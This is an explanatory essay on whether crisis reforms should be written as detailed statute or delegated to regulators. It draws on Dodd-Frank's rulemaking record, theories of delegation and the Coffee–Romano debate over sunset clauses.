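# Statutory detail or delegated rulemaking: writing crisis reforms that last

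## What Dodd-Frank fixed in law and what it left to regulators

The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, which President Obama signed on July 21, 2010, is the main American legislative response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Congress wrote some of the Act as finished law and, in much of the rest, instructed regulators to work out the details later. Legislators must choose what to settle in law and what to delegate after any crisis, and those now writing laws for artificial intelligence face the same choice. Dodd-Frank is a useful case because sixteen years have passed and its provisions have fared very differently.

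The crisis began with home loans. Lenders relaxed their standards during years of double-digit price rises, and large financial firms invested borrowed money, which magnified any loss. As a result, a setback in a $1 trillion segment of the housing market produced losses many times that size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. In September 2008 the government took control of the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion to keep it from bankruptcy. Many of the failing firms were not banks, and no regulator was responsible for monitoring risk across the whole system. In *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States*, the political scientists Woolley and Ziegler (2011) list among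 the crisis's harms the rise in unemployment from 4.5 percent in April 2007 to 10.1 percent in October 2009.

In the preamble to the *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, the U.S. Congress listed its aims as promoting financial stability, ending "too big to fail" and taxpayer bailouts, and protecting consumers from abusive practices. The Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, to oversee the financial system as a whole, and placed the largest banks under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a procedure for winding up failing financial firms. It moved more derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) onto regulated exchanges. Its "Volcker rule" barred banks from certain kinds of risky trading.

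All this takes 848 pages, a count that the law librarians' legislative history, LLSDC's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Financial Protection Act*, confirms. Two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, set that number beside the 37 pages of the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, the law that separated deposit banking from the securities business. They then added the part Congress had not written, almost 400 further pieces of rulemaking. By July 2012 regulators had finished a third of these, at a length of 8,843 pages, and Haldane and Madouros projected a final total of 30,000. (Tripling the first third gives nearer 26,500, so the projection is a rough one.)

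The comparison is slightly unfair to Dodd-Frank, because Congress spread its response to the Depression over several statutes, and Dodd-Frank amends many of them at once. But the two laws do differ in method. The best-known part of the 1933 law was a prohibition addressed to banks, while the *New York Times* described the 2010 law as a "missive to federal agencies", in a passage quoted in *Rulemaking Requirements and Authorities in the Dodd-Frank Act* (Copeland, 2010).

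### From statute to binding rule

Most of Dodd-Frank reaches firms through delegated rulemaking, in which a statute orders or permits an agency to write binding rules that fill in the detail. Section 168, for example, authorizes the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors to write rules for the stricter supervision of large firms and gives it 18 months to issue them in final form. A bank reading the statute in 2010 could learn that it would face yearly stress tests and have to file a "living will", a plan for its own orderly failure, but it had to wait for the Board to set the details of both.

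The agency normally makes rules by notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes the final rule. This can happen long after enactment. A proposal on the terms of certain financial contracts, which the law firm Orrick summarized in *Dodd-Frank Act*, was open for comment until October 18, 2016, more than six years after the president signed the Act. Congress can also change the procedure. Copeland, who reviewed the Act for the Congressional Research Service in its first months, found that some provisions require notice and comment, some prohibit it, and most do not specify a method.

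A final rule usually has its own timetable, the law firm Davis Polk noted, so a firm may have months or years before it must comply. In the meantime, the firm can sue, alone or through a trade association. A judge may uphold the rule, strike it down, or send it back to the agency for a better justification. For example, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association sued the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main derivatives regulator, over how far the agency's rules on swaps, a common type of derivative, apply across borders. The court sent the matter back to the CFTC, which issued its final response in August 2016, Orrick reported.

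Once a rule is in place, examiners supervise firms by reading their plans, asking for data and bringing enforcement cases. Without these checks, a rule mainly binds firms that would have behaved well anyway.

Congress can avoid most of this sequence with a self-executing provision, statutory text that binds firms from a set date without any agency rule. Section 716, for example, denies federal assistance to swap dealers. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, worked out the section's effective date from the statute alone. The derivatives title took effect on July 16, 2011, 360 days after enactment, and section 716 took effect two years later. Where the Act names no other date, a note in the U.S. Code sets the default as July 22, 2010, one day after enactment.

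Even provisions that needed no regulation could have unclear effective dates. Five days after the signing, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Effective Dates Lack Clarity* (2010) reported that compliance experts were unsure when some such consumer and mortgage provisions took effect. Congress had tied many dates to the day powers would transfer to the new consumer bureau, and left that day to be chosen within a window of 6 to 12 months after enactment.

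A statute can combine the two methods through a fallback provision, a rule that applies automatically if the agency misses its deadline. US lawyers call this a statutory hammer. Dodd-Frank has one for its mortgage reforms. Congress ordered final rules within 18 months of the transfer of powers, according to a passage quoted on the compliance site BankersOnline. Any section still without its rule on that date would take effect anyway, according to a statutory note in the U.S. Code, as reprinted on the site CustomsMobile.

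Other choices concern whom a law covers and who pays for its enforcement. A bright-line threshold is a number in the law, such as an amount of assets or (in AI statutes) training compute, that determines who is covered without anyone's judgment. Dodd-Frank's best-known threshold put every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Congress rejected others, including an amendment capping each bank at 10 percent of the nation's insured deposits. The Senate voted it down 61 to 33, American Banker reported in *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*. Insulated funding is money that reaches a regulator without a yearly vote of the legislature. The consumer bureau is funded this way, because the statute sets its budget as a percentage of the Federal Reserve's, which Congress doesn't vote on either.

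The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule with simple majorities and the president's signature, and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one. In 2010, Copeland listed it among Congress's tools for overseeing Dodd-Frank rules, but claimed only that a resolution could draw attention to a rule. That was a reasonable estimate at the time, since presidents seldom agree to cancel rules made by their own appointees. A rule is at greater risk when a new president takes office soon after it becomes final.

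Dodd-Frank gave unlimited deposit insurance to checking accounts that pay no interest, subject to a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The coverage lapsed at the end of 2012. Dodd-Frank also narrowed preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in consumer finance. A state consumer finance law that treats national banks no worse than other banks is now preempted only if it prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's exercise of its powers.

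### Why Congress delegated so much

The Act's supporters were short of time and votes. The administration published its plan in June 2009, and the president signed the Act thirteen months later. Woolley and Ziegler point out that economic stimulus and health reform ranked higher on his agenda during that period. In January 2010 the Democrats lost a Massachusetts seat, and with it the sixtieth vote they needed to stop a filibuster in the Senate. The Senate passed the final text by 60 votes to 39, with none to spare. 788 organizations had registered to lobby on the bill, nearly two-thirds of them from outside finance. It seems unlikely that the same coalition could have settled several hundred detailed rules in the same months, though no source can show what a slower Congress would have done.

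The subject was also difficult, and government had never regulated parts of it. A 2000 statute had barred federal agencies from regulating the new derivatives markets, so Congress had no existing rules to copy when it wrote a framework for them in 2010. Woolley and Ziegler describe how, once the shape of the oversight council was clear, debate on systemic risk moved to definitions, procedures and degrees of discretion, which very few members of Congress could follow closely.

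Congress could postpone other disputes. After Lehman, everyone accepted that some large firms outside banking needed watching, but they disagreed about which ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed bank-style regulation for large nonbank companies and worried about General Electric and the carmakers' finance subsidiaries, while labor and consumer groups wanted hedge funds and private equity covered. Congress did not name the firms or set a size threshold. It let the council designate a nonbank firm by a two-thirds vote, under criteria that the council would develop itself. The dispute over the Federal Reserve ended in a similar way. An early Senate draft proposed stripping the Fed of all its regulatory powers, while the House wanted it to act as the council's agent. In the enacted version, the Fed's chairman has one of the council's ten votes, and the Fed does much of the supervising.

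Postponing decisions suited both camps because it gave "partisans on both sides a second chance to influence the outcome", as the *New York Times* article cited in Copeland's study put it. An industry or consumer group that lost in the Senate could try again by commenting on the proposed rules.

Finally, Dodd-Frank relied mostly on existing agencies. By Woolley and Ziegler's count, Congress created only one new agency. It abolished one, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and otherwise gave new powers to regulators that already had staff, procedures and long relationships with the firms they oversaw. The banks preferred this because they didn't have to get used to a new regulator. Within fifteen months of enactment, Woolley and Ziegler saw that the arrangement gave regulators room to make important changes but also gave hostile interests room to weaken both the future rules and the agencies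 writing them.

### Durability, and five ways to lose a reform

Durability, as the term is used from this point on, is whether a provision still binds the firms it was aimed at, at about its original strength, years after enactment. The presence of the words in the statute book does not settle that. A reform can disappear in five ways:

1. The agency never writes the rule. Congress may have ordered it without a deadline, or only permitted it; where the statute reads "may", Copeland observed, an agency can issue rules on all, some or none of the provisions.
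2. A later rule weakens it. The agency that wrote a rule through notice and comment can rewrite it through notice and comment, under new leadership with other views.
3. The regulator lacks the money or the will to enforce it. Congress can attach conditions to an agency's yearly appropriation, a lever that does not work in the same way on agencies with insulated funding.
4. The legislature amends or repeals it.
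5. A court strikes it down. Dodd-Frank authorized the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let certain shareholders nominate company directors, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010), an overview of the investor-protection title, explains. The SEC's rule on the subject fell in a federal appeals court in 2011.

These can work together. Woolley and Ziegler trace a long decline in Glass-Steagall's separation of banking from securities before Congress effectively repealed it in 1999, sixty-six years after enacting it. From the late 1970s, the barriers between types of financial firm weakened, companies used holding-company structures to enter markets once closed to them, and regulators were eager to encroach on one another's jurisdictions. The repeal looks like a clear case of the fourth, but a good part of the separation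 had already gone by then.

A reform that lasts is not necessarily a good one. The 2000 ban on regulating derivatives lasted a decade, until Dodd-Frank undid it, and few people would now treat its survival as evidence that it was a good law. A reform also counts as lost under the definition above even when the agency that relaxed it was correcting a mistake. Haldane (2013), in *Turning the red tape tide*, argued that financial regulation may be "locked in" much as the QWERTY keyboard is, because each crisis adds a layer, and the regulators, lawyers and firms that have learned to work with the layers have reasons to keep them.

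Haldane's main example is the risk-weighting of bank capital, under which a bank needs less capital against assets that count as safer. The 1988 Basel Accord, the international agreement that introduced it, was 30 pages long. By 2010 its successor was 616 pages long, and large banks were using their own models to calculate the weights. Haldane and Madouros tested how well the method had worked at about 100 large global banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the crisis. Risk-weighted capital before the crisis did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. Capital divided by total unweighted assets, a much cruder measure, was significantly lower at the banks that failed, by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

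So a rule had lasted more than twenty years, and grown twentyfold, while doing poorly at the job regulators kept it for. But the same speech also reports that among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the ranking reversed, and risk-weighted capital predicted failure where the simple ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that an existing limit on the simple ratio may have pushed American banks toward riskier assets that only the weighted measure would catch, or that elaborate rules do better where risks are easier to calibrate. Two weeks after the speech, Kwak (2012) described the wider argument between simple and complex rules as mostly a shouting match over broad principles. This evidence doesn't fully support either side.

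## Deciding what to write into the statute and what to delegate

Drafters usually choose between statute and regulation provision by provision, and often several times within one provision. In Dodd-Frank, for example, Congress set the $50 billion threshold for stricter supervision itself but left the content of the stress tests to the Federal Reserve. It could instead have written the tests into the Act and let the Fed pick the banks. Coverage, duties, start dates and penalties are separate decisions, and political scientists and lawyers have several theories of how legislators make them.

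### What legislators gain and lose by delegating

Epstein and O'Halloran argue in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that legislators delegate a decision when writing the detail themselves would hurt them more politically than losing control of it. A manufacturer faces a similar choice between making a part and buying it from a supplier. Writing detail takes time and expertise, and members trade favors over it. Delegation avoids these problems, but officials may use the power for ends the legislators oppose.

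Their opening case is military base closures. By the late 1980s many members of Congress wanted to close surplus bases and save between $2 billion and $5 billion a year, but each wanted to keep the one in their own state or district. If Congress had written the list itself, senior members could have protected their own districts. The Defense Department might have produced a partisan list, and the Democratic majority remembered that the closings after Vietnam had fallen largely on Democrats. So in 1988 Congress gave the job to a twelve-member commission. The defense secretary had fifteen days to accept or reject the commission's whole list. The list then took effect unless Congress, which could not amend it, voted it down within forty-five working days. The commission chose 86 bases for closure, and the House overwhelmingly rejected a motion to disapprove the list. Congress used nearly the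 same procedure three more times.

For the book's wider evidence, Epstein and O'Halloran calculated the share of provisions that delegated policy to the executive in each of 257 important postwar laws. Bills from the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee were among those that delegated least, and bills from Armed Services delegated most. Individual laws differed just as widely. In 1974 Congress raised the minimum wage to $2.30 in three steps, which left officials nothing to decide. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and let the Environmental Protection Agency decide what was best.

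How much Congress delegates also depends on whether it trusts the president. *Delegating Powers* tests whether Congress gives the executive less discretion when the other party holds the White House, and the results broadly support the idea. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2010, so the theory predicts that a law like Dodd-Frank would delegate heavily.

A legislature that distrusts the executive can write detailed law only if it has the capacity to draft it. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Deliberate Discretion?*, compared Medicaid laws across American states, using length as a measure of detail. Legislatures in conflict with the governor wrote longer laws, but mainly where they had the professional capacity to do so. A part-time legislature may distrust the governor intensely and still pass a short, vague statute. Congress in 2010 had plenty of expert staff but was short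 of time.

Another reason to delegate after a crisis is that the rules will have to be revised. Wall (2015), an economist at the Atlanta Fed, points out that financial firms respond to new rules in ways nobody can fully predict. Congress knows how hard it will be to pass a second law, and a broad grant of authority lets the agency revise the rules without one.

Romano's less flattering explanation, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, is that legislators delegate to avoid blame. They can tell voters that they acted, take credit if the rules work, and criticize the agency if they don't. Her main evidence is Dodd-Frank's timetable, which she considers absurd for a Congress that really wanted agencies to gather information. But legislators could want good rules and also want to avoid blame, and the timetable is weaker evidence than it looks. Romano notes that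 Congress often sets deadlines it doesn't expect agencies to meet, and that one theory explains them as a way of giving constituents grounds to sue a slow agency.

### Controlling the agency after enactment

*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) argues that a legislature that delegates can still influence the result through procedure. When an agency must give notice, hear comments and justify its decisions, interested groups learn of its plans early and alert their allies in Congress. The enacting coalition can also favor its own supporters in decisions made after its members have left office, by choosing who gets a hearing and who carries the burden of proof.

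Military base closings show how strongly a procedural requirement in a statute can constrain an agency. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental impact statement before any base could be closed. The law did not forbid closings, but the Defense Department closed no bases for the next dozen years. When the department tried to shrink Loring Air Force Base in Maine, the paperwork gave local opponents time to organize. The Senate passed a bill to protect the base, and the department gave up before the House could act.

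Opponents of a law can use procedure as well. Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), argued that American agencies are often badly designed because people who never wanted them help design them. A bill's sponsors need votes, and opponents ask in return for extra reviews, divided authority and chances to appeal. Even the sponsors may restrict the agency, since they expect their opponents to run it one day. The 1988 commission law had a clause of this sort, which allowed a base to close only if the savings would exceed the costs within six years. A Virginia congressman had asked for it to protect Fort Monroe in his district. The fort still contained unexploded Confederate shells, and cleaning it up would have cost more than closing it could save for at least twenty-five years. Fort Monroe stayed open, and the same clause exempted the bases in the worst condition elsewhere.

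Under both theories, a drafter should consider that any procedural step a friendly group can use to hold the agency to its task is also available to an unfriendly one. The SEC had been preparing its rule on shareholder nominations of directors for well over a decade, Romano notes, but a court struck it down in 2011 after finding its cost-benefit analysis inadequate.

### Precision and staying power

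How precise a provision should be and who should write it are separate questions. Congress can enact a vague standard, and an agency can turn it into an exact number. Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit, while a court or official gives a standard its content afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to follow and enforce, because everyone must figure out what they mean in each case. A rule is worth the extra work when the same situation arises thousands of times, but a standard takes less work overall when situations are rare and unforeseeable.

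Writing a reform into a statute, even in precise terms, doesn't make it permanent, because one Congress can't stop the next from repealing an ordinary law. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, such as a supermajority requirement, from functional entrenchment. A policy is functionally entrenched when it changes who holds political power, or makes reversal harder, so that later majorities leave it alone even though they are free to repeal it.

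Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows this process in several general-interest reforms after enactment. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around open competition, so few firms had reason to want the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did worse. Epstein and O'Halloran use it as an example of painfully detailed legislation, because Congress itself specified the cut from fourteen tax brackets to two. But the lobbies and committees that had produced the old tax code were still there, and Congress added new brackets in 1990 and 1993. The detailed text kept officials from changing the reform, but the main threat came from lobbies and Congress.

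### Whether to lock in a law passed in a crisis

All of this helps a drafter make a provision last, but it doesn't settle whether a law written in a panic should last. The law professors John Coffee and Roberta Romano have argued about that question for more than a decade.

Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. Investors are numerous and scattered, so they organize badly, while financial firms are few, cohesive and rich, so in ordinary times the firms win. A crisis makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organize the scattered majority, and they pass a reform. Then public attention fades, regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve". He expects the cycle to be worst for regulation of systemic risk,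 the danger that one firm's failure brings down others, because even the unions and pension funds that usually speak for investors may fear that tighter lending will cost jobs.

*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the cycle back to 1720, when Parliament banned companies from forming without a royal charter after the South Sea Bubble. The American securities laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century before they were seriously loosened, and Coffee thinks Dodd-Frank had a few years at most. A cycle that can take five years or a hundred is hard to test. The 1720 ban is also an awkward example for him. He describes it as an overreaction, the South Sea Company supported it to keep out competitors, and it lasted until industry and the railroads needed large amounts of capital. It seems more like a bad crisis law that nobody could remove, which is the problem Romano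 complains about.

*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a pattern that only adds regulation. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what happened, so it adopts ready-made solutions. These are bound to contain mistakes because markets keep changing, and the mistakes are hard to remove because a repeal must get through both chambers and past the president. Dodd-Frank fits the first part of this pattern well. Congress had set up a commission to find the causes of the crisis, but Wall notes that the president signed the Act six months before the commission reported.

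Romano thinks that handing the problem to experts would not solve it. Central bankers negotiated the Basel capital rules over years, with much less press attention than Congress gets, yet the rules still encouraged banks around the world to hold mortgage securities. Haldane's criticism of the same rules supports a similar conclusion. If regulators are as likely as legislators to be wrong, the most important thing is how soon someone has to review their decisions.

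Her remedy is a sunset clause set at five or six years. She knows that a bare expiry date can produce a formality, so she adds several parts:

- criteria for judging the law, written into it at the start, such as its effect on the stability of banks;
- a panel of independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president, to recommend repeal, renewal or revision;
- a timetable that sends the recommendation to a floor vote if the committees sit on it;
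- money for the review, perhaps from a fee on the industry.

Agencies would also get wider powers to grant waivers and run small experiments.

Romano reports two objections from Coffee. The first is that industry would capture the review, since it would happen when the public had stopped watching. The second is that the review is unnecessary, because agencies correct the worst mistakes anyway. Romano answers that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers are active in quiet years too, that businesses often disagree with one another, and that public hearings are harder to capture than technical rulemaking. She also argues that the two objections contradict each other, since an agency captured by industry could hardly be trusted to repair the law in the public interest. That last reply is a little too quick, because a captured agency could remove the real mistakes and the useful parts together,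 and it would be hard to tell them apart.

Coffee and Romano read the same example in opposite ways. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron accounting scandal, required outside auditors to check companies' internal controls. Congress had copied the requirement from a 1991 banking law, and complying with it proved very expensive for small companies. Coffee sees this as a flaw that lawmakers and regulators quickly fixed, because the auditing regulator relaxed its standard in 2006 and Congress exempted newer companies in 2012. Romano notes that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms, and says that regulators had acted earlier largely because Congress was threatening to. Partial relief after four years and an exemption after eight could support either view.

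The main disagreement is over whether a law should continue or end if Congress does nothing. Under a sunset, it ends. A five-year sunset on Dodd-Frank would have fallen in July 2015, when Republicans controlled both chambers, and nearly all of them had opposed the Act in 2010. Romano would limit debate on renewal so that a minority couldn't block it with a filibuster, but that would not have helped against a hostile majority. She accepts that the prospect of smaller majorities is one reason Democrats would not have wanted a sunset. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a milder version for regulatory programs generally. It required a review and guaranteed a vote, but let the program continue if Congress failed to act. For a reform whose opponents are better organized than its supporters, his version seems safer, though it would remove fewer bad laws.

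Experience with sunsets does not settle the matter. Thirty-five states passed sunset laws for their agencies in the late 1970s, and the studies Romano cites are mildly favorable. States usually set the interval at four to twelve years, according to the Mercatus Center (2015). The reviews improved how agencies worked and ended some of them, though no major ones, and several states gave up the reviews because part-time legislators lacked the time. None of this tested sunsets on a crisis statute that a powerful industry fought. Kysar (2011) opposes sunsets more generally in *Lasting legislation*. She argues that they harm the political process and doubts that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, the main benefit Romano expects.

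According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal of a temporary law depends on the permanent policy that applies if it lapses, and on whether certain key legislators find that policy acceptable. How the temporary law has performed may not matter. For a crisis reform, the permanent policy is usually the law from before the crisis, and legislators who were comfortable with that law have little reason to bargain.

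Adler and Walker (2023) worry that broad grants of power create a democratic deficit as they age. They want Congress to return to regularly reauthorizing regulatory statutes, with sunset clauses to force a decision in some fields but not in those where the drawbacks would be too great. Sunsets can also win votes for a bill. Congress put one in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 because, Romano suggests, enough members of both parties were uneasy about the new police powers that party discipline could not guarantee passage.

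There is also evidence against the sine curve. In *After Dodd-Frank*, Ziegler and Woolley (2015) studied rulemaking on derivatives and systemic risk. They found that small pro-reform organizations joined with other groups in a "stability alliance", which kept industry from dominating the process as much as it had after earlier reforms. So public attention can fade without giving banks full control of rulemaking, at least for the first few years.

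### Putting numbers on the choice

A small calculation shows how the risks trade off. All its probabilities are invented except the 72 percent chance that an agency ever writes a delegated rule. That figure comes from Dodd-Frank, under which regulators had finished 280 of 390 required rules by 2017.

Suppose first that Congress writes a duty directly into the statute. Each year there is a 3 percent chance that Congress repeals it, and a 10 percent chance that it goes out of date because firms have changed what they do and the words no longer reach them. The chance that it is still intact after ten years is

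0.97^10 × 0.90^10 ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent.

Now suppose that Congress delegates the same duty. The agency may never write the rule. If it does, there is an 8 percent chance each year that a later rule weakens it, but only a 3 percent chance that it goes out of date, because the agency can update it. The chance that it is intact after ten years is

0.72 × 0.92^10 × 0.97^10 ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent.

The fixed text does slightly better than the delegated rule, but only if it goes out of date at less than about 11 percent a year. The delegated rule takes its biggest loss at the start, when the agency may fail to write it, and then declines more slowly, so the two are level at 13 percent after about fifteen years. If the agency were certain to write the rule, the rule's ten-year figure would rise to 32 percent, higher than the fixed text's.

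The calculation favors delegation by leaving out the risk that Congress will repeal the delegated power. Adding the same 3 percent yearly risk of repeal lowers the delegated rule's figure to 17 percent, and the fixed text then does better unless its yearly risk of becoming outdated reaches nearly 14 percent. The calculation also treats each year's risk as independent, but in practice the risks cluster because a new administration can start rewriting many rules in the same year. A three-point gap between made-up numbers is a poor reason to choose a drafting method, but drafters can use the break-even point to see which estimates are worth debating.

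### Questions to ask of each provision

The theories and the calculation suggest some questions that a drafter can put to each provision in turn.

1. Does anyone yet know what the rule should be? If experts still disagree about what caused the crisis, an exact requirement in the statute is a guess that will be hard to correct.
2. How quickly will the regulated activity change, compared with how often the legislature returns to the subject?
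3. Will the provision apply to thousands of similar cases, or to a few unusual ones?
4. Would it still work if someone who disliked it ran the agency?
5. What binds firms if the agency never writes the rule?
6. When the law comes up for review, does it continue or lapse if nobody can assemble a majority?
7. Who will have built a business, a career or a compliance system around the provision, and so have a reason to defend it?

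The answers will often conflict. For instance, delegation makes sense when the regulated activity changes quickly, but fixed text is safer when opponents of the reform are likely to take control of the agency. When both are true, a drafter can write the basic duty into the statute and leave the technical measure of compliance to the agency.

### Why a provision's fate does not prove what caused it

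Counting how many fixed and how many delegated provisions of Dodd-Frank survived would not settle these questions, because Congress did not choose at random which provisions to write out. It tends to write detail where a matter is simple or popular. A minimum wage fits in one line of text, and most voters understand it. A provision like that might last just as long if an agency had written it. Congress leaves difficult and disputed matters to agencies, and provisions on those matters would probably have been hard to keep in place however they were drafted.

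The stakes for industry differ as well. A rule that threatens a large bank's main source of profit will attract more lobbying and lawsuits than a new disclosure form, whether Congress or an agency wrote it. Coffee explains much of what happened to Dodd-Frank without mentioning drafting. He says that the crash of 1929 produced more vivid villains and that the public in 2008 barely understood systemic risk. He also notes that Europe had undone far less of its post-crisis regulation by 2018, possibly because no single party can take control of the European Union as one can of Congress.

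Comparing whole statutes has the same weakness. Romano (2024) asks whether her own iron law has empirical foundations. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* reports that, compared with other financial laws, crisis laws tend to come from Congresses with more liberal members and to follow heavier press attention to banking. Either difference could affect both how Congress drafts a law and how long the law lasts.

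There are also few cases. Dodd-Frank has hundreds of provisions, but they all went through the same elections, so they provide far fewer than hundreds of independent tests. It is more useful to look at how each provision was lost. If a duty never took effect because an agency never wrote the rule, statutory text that needed no rule would have avoided that failure, whatever Congress or the courts might have done later.

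## Ordering regulators to write rules

When Congress orders an agency to write a rule, the agency may fail to do so, leaving firms with no rule to follow. For seven years, a law firm tracked how many of Dodd-Frank's rulemaking orders regulators had carried out.

### Counting the rules

The number of rules the Act orders depends on what one treats as an order. Copeland searched the text of the Act for the words "rule" and "regulation" and found 330 provisions that require or permit a federal agency to write rules. Of these, 148 are orders, and the other 182 say an agency "may" write rules or must write whatever rules it thinks necessary. Davis Polk, which tracked the rules for its clients, counted 398 required rulemakings and later 390.

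Davis Polk's figure is higher than Copeland's, even though it leaves out the permissive provisions, mainly because the firm counts shared duties differently. Its *Dodd-Frank's Seventh Anniversary* (2017) explains in a footnote that when the Act tells several regulators each to adopt a rule, the firm counts one requirement per regulator. Copeland usually counted such a provision once, and he left out requirements that were only part of a larger one. Neither figure predicts how many documents the agencies would publish, since one rule can satisfy several requirements. Some provisions also need rules without mentioning them, such as Section 732, which tells the CFTC to make futures brokers keep their research staff apart from their traders. In 2010, estimates of the total ranged from Davis Polk's first figure of 243 to the Chamber of Commerce's 520.

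About 30.9 percent of the required rules were final in July 2012. The table gives later figures from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), Davis Polk (2014), Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016) and the 2017 update.

| July | Final rules | Passed deadlines with no final rule | Rules not yet proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 158 of 398 (39.7%) | 172 of 279 (61.6%) | 127 |
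| 2014 | 208 of 398 (52.3%) | 127 of 280 (45.4%) | 96 |
| 2016 | 274 of 390 (70.3%) | 61 of 271 (22.5%) | 80 |
| 2017 | 280 of 390 (71.8%) | not reported | 80 |

The agencies did not become more punctual, although the column on deadlines may give that impression. Nearly all the deadlines had passed by July 2013, so almost every rule with a deadline that agencies finished after that month was late. (The number of passed deadlines falls from 280 to 271, which can only mean that the firm revised its list.)

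Even so, deadlines seem to have helped, even when agencies missed them. Subtracting the rules with deadlines from the totals leaves about 119 without one. By July 2013 agencies had finished 43 percent of those and 38 percent of the rules with deadlines. But over the next three years they finished about 103 more rules with deadlines and only 13 more without. By 2016 they had not proposed 40 percent of the rules without deadlines, compared with 12 percent of those with deadlines. Congress probably set deadlines for the provisions it cared about most, so part of this gap would have appeared without them.

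Progress on the Dodd-Frank rules almost stopped after 2016. Regulators met only six more requirements in the year to July 2017, and the number of rules they had not yet proposed stayed at 80. By then, their Dodd-Frank proposals and final rules filled 26,430 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Davis Polk gave up its full anniversary report that year because every financial regulator except the consumer bureau had paused work on the Act.

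No one seems to have made a comparable count since. A new one would be somewhat higher, because the SEC adopted overdue rules on executive pay in 2022, including one that requires companies to recover bonuses based on mistaken accounts. Anyone updating the count would also have to decide how to count rules that agencies finished and later weakened.

### Why some agencies finished sooner

The agencies finished their rules at very different rates. By July 2014 the CFTC had finished 50 of its 60 rules, or 83 percent, according to Dodd-Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers* (2014). The bank regulators had finished 70 of 135 (52 percent), the SEC 42 of 95 (44 percent) and all other agencies 46 of 108 (43 percent). Delay is usually blamed on lobbying, lawsuits, tight budgets and the need for several agencies to agree, but judging by the first three, the CFTC should have been among the slowest.

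In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Wilmarth (2013) puts most of the blame on the financial industry. He writes that firms lobbied agencies to delay or weaken rules, trade groups sued to overturn finished ones, and the industry helped elect a House majority that tried to repeal parts of the Act and hold down agency budgets. There is good evidence for the lobbying. According to a Sunlight Foundation study cited by Copeland, the CFTC held 192 meetings with outside groups in the ten weeks to October 4, 2010. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs each came sixteen times. Industry also sent most of the comments on many proposals. But the CFTC still finished its rules first, so lobbying may have affected the rules' content more than their timing.

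Budgets only partly explain why some agencies finished more of their rules than others. Congress votes every year on funding for the CFTC and the SEC, and House Republicans voted in 2012 to cut the CFTC's. The main bank regulators do not depend on that vote, yet they finished a far smaller share of their rules than the CFTC and only a slightly larger share than the SEC. More money would presumably have helped the SEC, which had more rules to write and a wider range of subjects to cover.

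The effect of the fear of lawsuits is harder to measure. *Dodd-Frank Act Regulations* (2011), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the CFTC and the SEC must by law consider certain costs and benefits of their rules, which gives challengers grounds to sue. The SEC may well have worked more slowly after it lost its shareholder-nomination rule in such a lawsuit, but the CFTC faced a similar legal risk and did not slow down as much.

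Joint rulemaking fits the record better as an explanation for the delays. Copeland found 25 provisions that give rulemaking duties to three or more agencies. GAO reviewed the regulators' work on the first rules and found that most of them had no written procedure for working together. The Financial Stability Oversight Council was supposed to help them coordinate, but by late 2011 it had done little beyond its own rules. Three years after enactment, the SEC (2013) still listed the Volcker rule, the rules on bankers' pay and a rule making lenders keep part of the risk on loans they sell as proposals. All three needed the agreement of several agencies. When agencies must adopt one text together, they can move only as fast as the least willing of them. The CFTC and the SEC had finished their joint definitions of swap terms by 2013, so an agreement between two agencies was evidently easier to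 reach.

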